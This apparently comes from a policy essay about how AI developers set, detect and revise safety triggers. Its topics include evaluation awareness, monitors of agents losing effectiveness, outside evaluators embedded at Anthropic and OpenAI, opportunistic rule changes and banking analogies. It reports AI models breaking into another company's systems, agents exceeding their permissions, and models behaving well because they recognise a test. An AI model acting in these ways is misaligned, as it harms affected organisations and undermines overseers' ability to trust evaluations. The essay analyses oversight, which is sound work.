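Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. By then its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported a large laboratory trial. Its results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

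An ambiguous threshold is more dangerous when passing it would be expensive for the company. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, because passing a higher threshold would have required very costly protections or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had passed one. A team that thinks there is an even chance it has passed a threshold can ask for one more study without lying, and no outsider could call that a breach. A company can also move the threshold, sometimes without announcing it.

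Anthropic, by contrast, activated its stricter protections in May 2025, and it describes its general approach to unclear cases as precautionary. That counts in its favour, but by its own account those protections were affordable, so activating them is weaker evidence of what it would do at a threshold that required it to stop.

One remedy is a rule that requires protections as soon as the developer can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, instead of waiting for proof that it is above. The biology case would have met that trigger. Outsiders can also examine a written argument for low risk more easily than they can measure a capability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated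 one, with an appendix on the differences.

Better access does not always remove the ambiguity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

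Testing has also become harder because frontier models now often suspect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI which showed that such awareness affects their behaviour. A low score may mean that the model is safe, or that it behaved well because it recognised the test. A rule that relies on a score should therefore also state what evidence the developer needs that the model did not suspect a test.

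### Events that nobody looked for

Events are usually easier to prove than capabilities. A log entry can settle whether an agent logged in to the payroll database at 9:14 on Friday night more conclusively than any biology test can settle what a model is able to do. Someone still has to read the log, though, before it can be used to show that a trigger has been met.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation with inadequate safeguards. Matias and Zhang report that model developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Even a strict rule triggered by such an incident would have had no effect at those firms.

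The stage of development at which people check a model also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

Companies often use a second AI model to review an agent's actions, and this monitor may also read the reasoning that the agent writes down as it works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how well such monitors can catch a misbehaving agent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*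 (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of them are weakening faster than they expected. The absence of an alert from a monitor is therefore becoming weaker evidence that nothing has happened.

A company may also prefer not to look for incidents. The deadline in California's law starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer doesn't have to report one it never discovers. Suppose that finding an incident costs a company $2 million in lost revenue and bad publicity, and that outsiders would find one in five of the incidents it misses. The company then does better by not looking, unless a missed incident costs it more than $10 million when it comes out. That threshold is lower if early discovery prevents harm the company would have to pay for, but few fines in the current laws come close to $10 million. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that New York's RAISE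 Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

A duty to keep logs helps because a missing record is much easier to prove than a hidden incident. A response rule can also treat a gap in the logs as a trigger. If an agent ran for six hours without a record, the company would have to respond as though the agent had exceeded its permissions during that time, so it could not avoid a shutdown by failing to keep records.

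Anthropic has set itself a goal of this kind. It plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The company describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Such logs also don't cover models that anyone can download and run, since the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. For those models, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain. They also want to make reports cheaper to file, which may matter more to a small firm than the threat of a fine.

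Employees can notice what the monitors miss. Besides protecting those who report breaches, a company can make sure that enough employees know what it has told the public. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gives staff with regular clearance the unredacted versions of its risk reports. An engineer who reads both versions can tell whether the public one leaves out something important, though she would still need documents to prove the omission to anyone else.

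### When most alarms are false

Closer monitoring produces more alarms, and most of them may be false. Suppose a company's monitoring software reviews 10,000 sessions in which an agent came across a password, and the agent exceeded its permissions in 100 of them. The software flags 90 of those 100, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless sessions, which adds 495 false alarms.

| | Real | Harmless | Share that are real |
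|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Sessions that set off the alarm | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Sessions that still look serious after a quick check | 81 | 99 | 45% |

Although the software is right about 95% of the time, only about 15% of its alarms are real, because harmless sessions far outnumber harmful ones. A rule that shut down the whole service at every alarm would do so needlessly 495 times. Customers would leave, and the engineers would soon start ignoring the alarm or make it less sensitive.

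In the last row of the table, the company first responds by pausing only the agent concerned, and a person spends an hour checking what it did. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the false ones. If a pause costs $1,000 and a needless shutdown costs $100,000, shutting down at every alarm wastes $49.5 million. Pausing first costs about $10.5 million, including the 99 needless shutdowns that still follow.

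Trying a cheaper step before shutdown misses nine more real cases than immediate shutdown does. Immediate shutdown is the better rule only if each of those cases would do more than about $4.3 million of harm. That may be true of an agent that controls a power station, so a rule for such agents should skip the cheaper step. It is less likely for an agent that sorts invoices.

The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common real incidents are at the time. If 10% of sessions involved real incidents, as might happen in the week after someone discovers a flaw in the model, two out of three alarms from the same software would be correct. A rule can account for this by starting at a higher step while a known flaw is unfixed.

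A mild first step also makes people more honest about triggers. An engineer will report a doubtful case more readily if the result is an hour's pause than if it is a shutdown for every customer, and her manager has less reason to argue with her. Similarly, when a developer can't tell whether a model has passed a threshold, it could first add temporary filters and ask an outsider to review the evidence, keeping the most burdensome protections for a later step. The early steps can use a crude measure that anyone can check, since a mistake does little harm, while the later ones require evidence more closely tied to the danger.

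A company may take the mildest step and go no further. A graded rule therefore needs a deadline. If nobody has cleared the case within, say, 48 hours, the company must take the next step, so delay brings a shutdown closer.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Until 2026, the person clearing a case would almost always have been an employee. That autumn, two leading developers began to give outsiders internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The stated aim was for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

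Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions. METR wrote in its November assessment that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

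Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The contrast suggests that companies most heavily protect facts about how they develop their models, and those facts are needed to tell whether a trigger based on automated research has been met.

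OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work.

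| | Access | Publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Its own conclusions, without a company veto | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | OpenAI can request redactions; special conditions for what employees say |
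| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, over which it has editorial control | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. This is the most serious restriction, because an incident may involve a model that OpenAI has not released, and the committee would then learn of the finding but customers would not.

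Apollo Research's terms show how far observing an incident can fall short of verifying it. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research's staff about an incident, Apollo Research cannot publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A refusal is informative, but it would not be enough to make a company forfeit a bond.

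In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who wants to report an incident quietly would therefore have good reason to go elsewhere. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

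### Auditors under state law

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, so legislators have begun to create a more permanent one. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on outside checks. One of them, SB 813, sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out of it.

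The companion law, AB 1405, sets standards for auditors' independence and transparency. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois went further in July, when its governor signed a law requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers.

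An annual audit can establish months later whether a company followed its rule, which is enough for a fine but too late for customers who need to know on Saturday morning whether the hospital needs six more days. An assessor who already works in the building could read the hospital's statement and the access logs that same day and publish a one-sentence finding on whether the exception applies.

Redaction would be a smaller obstacle to such a ruling than to a full report. METR was able to share its main conclusions about Anthropic even though it had to withhold most of the evidence, and a one-sentence ruling on a trigger reveals even less. Customers would have to take the assessor's word for it, so they would need to know that she does not depend on the company for her income. Before any incident happens, the company would also have to give her the right to publish her ruling, since during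 an incident it might prefer that she said nothing.

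## Opportunism: changing the rule when it is about to bind

An assessor inside the company can only apply the rule as written. If the company expects her ruling to be expensive, it can change the rule first.

*Opportunism* means changing or reinterpreting a rule because following it would now hurt the company. It is hard to prove because companies also change rules for good reasons, and outsiders see a new document and an explanation either way. Suppose the company in the Friday-night example extends its shutdown deadline from four hours to twelve. The reason may be that its engineers found that a fast shutdown corrupts customers' records, or that a large customer complained. The company would mention the corrupted records in either case, and the corruption might be real even if the complaint prompted the change.

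### What the timing of a change reveals

A company can discover a flaw in its rule at any time, but loosening the rule saves it money mainly when the rule is about to apply. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a company finds a real flaw and loosens the rule to fix it. When no trigger is near, the monthly chance that it loosens the rule only to save money is 0.5%, so four out of five loosenings are honest. When a trigger is a few weeks away, that chance rises to 10%, and only one loosening in six is honest.

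These invented figures understate the share of loosenings that are honest, because staff study a threshold most closely, and so find most of its flaws, when a model is approaching it. If the chance of finding a real flaw rises to 6% near the trigger, about 38% of loosenings are honest. Outsiders still have good reason to be suspicious, and an honest company suffers from that suspicion.

Changing the rule after the trigger has fired does more damage than changing it earlier, because people have already relied on the old rule. Customers signed contracts and decided against a second supplier because they expected a shutdown within four hours. Even a well-founded change comes too late for them to adjust.

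Tightening a rule rarely saves money, so it is much less suspicious at any time, though it may still be an overreaction.

### Europe's deficit limit

The best-known case of governments loosening a rule after breaking it is the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact. In 1997, EU members agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national income, and countries in the euro could be fined for staying above the limit. Germany had pushed for the pact more than any other member.

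By 2003, Germany and France were over the EU's budget deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP. That November, the European Commission asked the EU's finance ministers to move the two countries a step closer to fines. The ministers suspended the procedure instead. The European Court of Justice annulled their decision in July 2004 because they had replaced the procedure in the law with one of their own. In 2005, the governments kept the limit but changed the law to accept more reasons for exceeding it and allow more time to get back under it.

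The reform had merits. Economists had complained for years that the pact pushed governments to cut spending in recessions, when cuts do most harm. But Portugal had faced the same procedure in 2002 and made painful cuts to comply. The governments found the rule too rigid only when the two largest economies in the euro broke it, and those two countries had votes on the reform. A sceptic could accept the case for the reform and still conclude that governments would relax the next rule for a large country too.

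### The change you would have chosen long before

In 1999, the economist Michael Woodford proposed a standard for policymakers, the *timeless perspective*, that also helps to separate learning from opportunism. Under this standard, a policymaker should follow the rule she would have wanted to commit to long ago, before anyone had formed expectations about today. She may use everything she has learned since, but she may not take advantage of people having already made their choices.

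Take the earlier case in which a day of running the faulty model earns the company $2 million but a day of expected leniency costs it only $1 million, so its best promise is to shut the model down after one day. On the night of an incident, the executives could write a new plan that looks best from that night onwards, which is to run the model for two days this time and shut it down after one day in every later incident. That would gain them $500,000. But the same reasoning would lead them to make the same exception at every later incident. From the timeless perspective, that night's incident is one of many that the rule had to cover, so the best plan is still to shut the model down after one day.

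Now suppose the engineers discover that harm builds up only half as fast as they had thought. A company that had known this from the start would have promised a shutdown after two days, so the timeless perspective allows the company to extend its deadline from one day to two. But customers have already signed their contracts, and tonight the company would earn most by running the model for four days. Running it for the third and fourth days would be opportunism, because the discovery justifies only the second, even though the company could cite it for all three.

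Higher costs can also justify a change, but only if a safeguard turns out to be far more expensive than anyone expected, because then the rule's author has learned something. She already accepted the expected cost when she made the promise.

The test's weakness is that only the company can apply it with full information, and people are good at persuading themselves that they would always have wanted what suits them now. Outsiders can at least compare the company's reasons for changing the rule with what it wrote when it adopted the rule.

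### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic later called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

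Anthropic said that its original plan had only partly worked. The policy had led its staff to build better safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions about biology, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped to use each threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. The test results were too ambiguous for that, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

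Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. A RAND report had found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

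The new version lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund call the first list relatively modest. It includes keeping Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers moved to the list of recommendations. In place of the pause, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

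Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the if-then commitment in 2023, led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund report his defence of it. He acknowledges that the move away from implied promises to pause is the biggest change, but stresses how much effort the existing protections took. He also argues that the highest security standards are out of reach for now and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

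Critics made two charges that are hard to reconcile. Some complained that Anthropic had let its commitment seem more binding than it was, given the escape clause in a footnote. Others argued that the commitment had been stronger than Anthropic now suggested, which would make version 3.0 a broken promise. Either way, readers have less reason to rely on the new commitments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

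Their verdict is mixed, though they were rather negative at first and became more positive as they studied the details. They would rather have a company admit its limits than keep a promise it won't carry out, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. But they also think a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not get the same reaction. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals in its roadmap.

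For the highest safety levels, the timing of version 3.0 is evidence against opportunism. Anthropic changed the rule before its models reached those levels, said openly that it was doing so, and did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Another threshold was much closer to being crossed. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, kept only a higher one, and made a similar written argument a recommendation to the industry.

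None of Anthropic's main reasons explains well why it made this duty voluntary when it was about to apply. Writing an argument takes staff time, but it doesn't require a government's help, and the company could do it without losing its place in the market. The change did little immediate damage, because Anthropic published its promised report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that same day, and its regular risk reports may cover some of the same material.

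Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The July version still contained the escape clause for industry-wide risk.

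### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main justification was that a careful company that stops alone may make the world more dangerous, because its rivals would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

Suppose the careful company's models account for 10% of the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models for the other 90%. If the company pauses and its rivals carry on as before, the total falls by a tenth. But if the pause raises the rivals' risk by a little over 11%, the total rises. That could happen if they hire the company's researchers, or if nobody is left to demonstrate stricter safeguards. If the pause instead alarms governments into acting, the rivals' risk falls too, and the total falls by more than a tenth. The argument therefore depends on a fairly small effect that could go either way and that nobody has measured.

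Anthropic could also have made this argument in 2023. It had rivals then, and wrote that danger from their models did not make danger from its own acceptable. By its own account, it also recognised that one company would probably struggle to build the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be coordinating by the time it needed them. In 2026 it had learned that this hope had failed, which was new information. But governments might always have failed to act, and a rule written from the timeless perspective would have specified in 2023 what the company would do in that case.

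Version 3.0 also changed the level of safeguards Anthropic starts from. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both follow the old rule, they keep their strong safeguards, since neither gives the other a reason to lower them. If both follow the new rule and neither has a clear lead, each keeps its weaker safeguards until the other adopts stronger ones.

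A single careless rival removes most of this difference, because it releases the companies under the old rule too. Several developers never promised to pause, so the old rule might well have led to the same safeguards. But Anthropic would have had to say publicly that a particular rival's conduct had released it from its own rule. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their commitments. They also point out that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has.

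### Changes that the announcements leave out

Readers can judge whether a change was opportunistic only if they know about it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account of it. The study covers the safety frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result.

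For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Some developers named the general subject without saying what had changed, as when a company writes that it has made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive". Such changes are treated as silent in the strict count but not in the lenient one.

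| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict count | Silent, lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
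| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, 64% of material changes were unannounced by the strict count and 30% by the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

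Across all twelve revisions, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes, so the frameworks have grown while many of their older commitments have been weakened. Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% on the strict count. This pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, the exception being Anthropic's first.

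Google DeepMind weakened its threshold for AI research without saying so. The threshold once referred to a model that substantially speeds up progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention the removal in its long explanation of version 3.0.

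Zhu considers two explanations. One is that the people who write a changelog record only the changes they meant to make. That would produce gaps, but it wouldn't make weakenings harder to find than strengthenings. The other, which fits the results better, is that organisations describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. This needn't be deliberate, since staff may be proud of the new parts.

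The study has serious limits. Claude models did the first round of coding and most of the checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models coded a sample and agreed with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less well on whether the company had announced the changes fully, partly or not at all, and this agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They did agree in 94% of cases on whether the account pointed to a change at all.

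The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting. It fell from 64% to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. Nobody has made the same count for other industries, so 64% may be normal for a corporate policy. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their exact size. It stayed the same when the coders changed, and Zhu has released the quotations behind each code so others can check the coding.

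A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, solves much of the problem. Anthropic published one for version 3.1 and described that version's two main edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. Zhu counted five material changes in that version. The redline showed all five, but the written summaries omitted two of them on the strict count. Anthropic has published redlines for most of its revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

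### OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

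An appendix describes safeguards for the High level, but the framework has no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it did. The rule therefore depended on that update, but the trigger came before OpenAI had made it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It introduced stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged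 its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on the meaning of "halt further development". On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written a standard for Critical models. On a looser reading, the new security controls were that standard, and OpenAI had to stop only work that fell short of them. OpenAI acted on something like the looser reading. It could also argue that the instruction did not apply until it had confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI did not mention the instruction to halt, or explain how it interpreted it, in any of its three posts before the release.

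The looser reading is defensible, because the halt was meant to put safeguards in place before work continued. OpenAI also accepted real setbacks, including a two-week pause in some of its training. But it chose the interpretation after it could see that the trigger might be met, and outsiders had no earlier statement to compare it with. A reinterpretation also leaves less evidence than an amendment, because the text stays the same.

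OpenAI is also changing the text, and wrote in August that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. By 28 September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules.

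Those plans would tighten the rule, so their timing is no reason for suspicion. But a large revision can tighten some commitments and quietly loosen others. OpenAI listed twelve changes in the 2025 version of its framework, while Zhu counted 42. One change missing from the list made it optional for OpenAI to continue giving outside researchers and governments access, which it had previously promised to do.

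### Rules for changing the rule

A company can limit its own opportunism by publishing, along with its response rule, the conditions under which it may change that rule.

The most useful condition is a notice period. In the example where harm turned out to build up half as fast, the company could gain by running the model for four days only because customers expected one day. If it must announce a four-day rule well in advance, customers expect four days and take some of their business elsewhere, leaving the company $1 million worse off per incident than under a two-day rule. With a notice period, even a selfish company would therefore choose the two-day rule, which is the change Woodford's test allows.

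Requiring a company to give notice before it loosens a rule works only if the notice period is longer than the company's advance warning of a trigger. Otherwise, the company will give notice when a model in training starts to look dangerous. Customers also need time to leave, so someone with a three-year contract needs either very long notice or the right to cancel. Six months might be a reasonable starting point for rules about incidents. Changes that tighten a rule can take effect at once.

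Current practice doesn't give customers time to prepare for a change. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect. California's law gives a developer thirty days to publish a materially changed framework and the reasons for the change, so the public may learn of a change after it is made. The European code requires a changelog, and the developer must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

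Advance notice of a rule change protects people less if they are not customers. Someone who might die in a pandemic has no business to take elsewhere, so the company loses nothing when she expects less of it. Protecting her requires a law that limits how far a company may loosen its rule, however much notice it gives.

A second condition is that the company may not loosen a rule while an incident under that rule is open. If the engineers make their discovery on the night of the incident, sticking to one day instead of two costs the company $1.25 million, even though the longer run would be justified. The company should usually accept that cost, because customers cannot check the discovery that night and a well-designed escape clause can deal with real emergencies. The rule also needs to define when an incident ends. Otherwise, the company could close an incident early to change the rule,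 or a steady run of small incidents could prevent it from ever fixing a bad rule. An outside assessor could decide when the incident is over.

For capability triggers, the freeze should start when the company can no longer confidently rule out that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could no longer rule this out for Astra. Anthropic came close on 10 February, when it still ruled the threshold out but warned that this was getting harder. Under such a freeze, Anthropic would probably have had to keep the duty to write an affirmative case until it had settled whether its current models had reached the threshold.

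The company should also list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Zhu proposes making this a legal duty. A redline would satisfy that duty mechanically, but a redline of a complete rewrite is hard to read and does not separate important edits from trivial ones, so readers need both the redline and the list. The company must also keep old versions online. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without giving it a new version number or address, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. This is the easiest of the conditions to meet, and a company could adopt it without waiting for its rivals.

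The same duty should apply when a company reinterprets a rule. If it decides that "halt further development" means "halt the work that does not meet our new controls", it should publish that reading and treat it as loosening the rule.

Outside approval is the most demanding condition, because an outsider with a veto can also block a good change. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides on changes to the framework. A safety group advises him, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without them. The board can reverse the decision. Everyone in this process belongs to the company that a halt would hurt.

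A company could limit the veto by requiring outside approval only when it wants to loosen the rule without full notice. It could then make any change by waiting six months, or loosen the rule sooner by convincing someone who does not share in its revenue. The approver would ask whether the company would have wanted the change if no incident were open and no model were close to the threshold. She would need to see the company's test results and training plans to answer, but she would not have to decide whether the new rule was good policy.

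## How public triggers have worked in banking, markets and software security

Few AI developers have had to follow a published rule when doing so was expensive, but bank supervisors, stock exchanges, central banks and security researchers have worked with public triggers for years. In each field, people learned to anticipate the trigger and plan for it, which sometimes changed its effect.

### Bank capital

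During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US supervisors left many failing banks open, partly because closing a bank is unpopular and easy to postpone. In 1991 Congress limited their discretion with *prompt corrective action*, which ties supervisors' duties to a bank's capital. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the procedure after the 2008 financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds that applied at the time.

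| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, % of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 6 or more | 5 or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

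Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money. A bank must pass all three tests to be in one of the top two categories. An undercapitalised bank must file a plan to rebuild its capital. Supervisors must impose harsher measures as its capital falls, and they must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. Few AI companies have published response rules as complete as these.

The results were poor. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories, and 270 of them failed. All of those failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the trigger, with a median loss of 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the procedure had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from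 chance. Of the 299 banks that did not fail, only 30 had recovered by the end of the period.

The main problem was that losses reach a bank's capital some time after borrowers stop paying. In early 2007, bad loans made up 1.29% of assets at the banks that later failed, twice the share at healthy ones. A year later the shares were 4.54% and 1.25%, yet only 22 banks nationwide were below the capital thresholds that quarter. Nearly half of the banks that triggered the procedure and failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

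The capital trigger's lateness is weak support for discretion, because supervisors already had the power to act earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, more than 80% had been on a supervisor's watch list within the two years before they failed. The median bank on a list had been there for 631 days. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or took it only days before the bank failed or reached the capital trigger. Often, only the trigger forced them to act.

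GAO recommended adding earlier triggers, which could be based on bad loans or heavy lending to one sector. Earlier triggers produce more false alarms. GAO's statistical model, applied to early 2008, gave the 25 banks that never reached the capital trigger an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. Four out of five banks at that level of risk would survive the year, so a supervisor could reasonably require such a bank to file a recovery plan but could hardly justify closing it.

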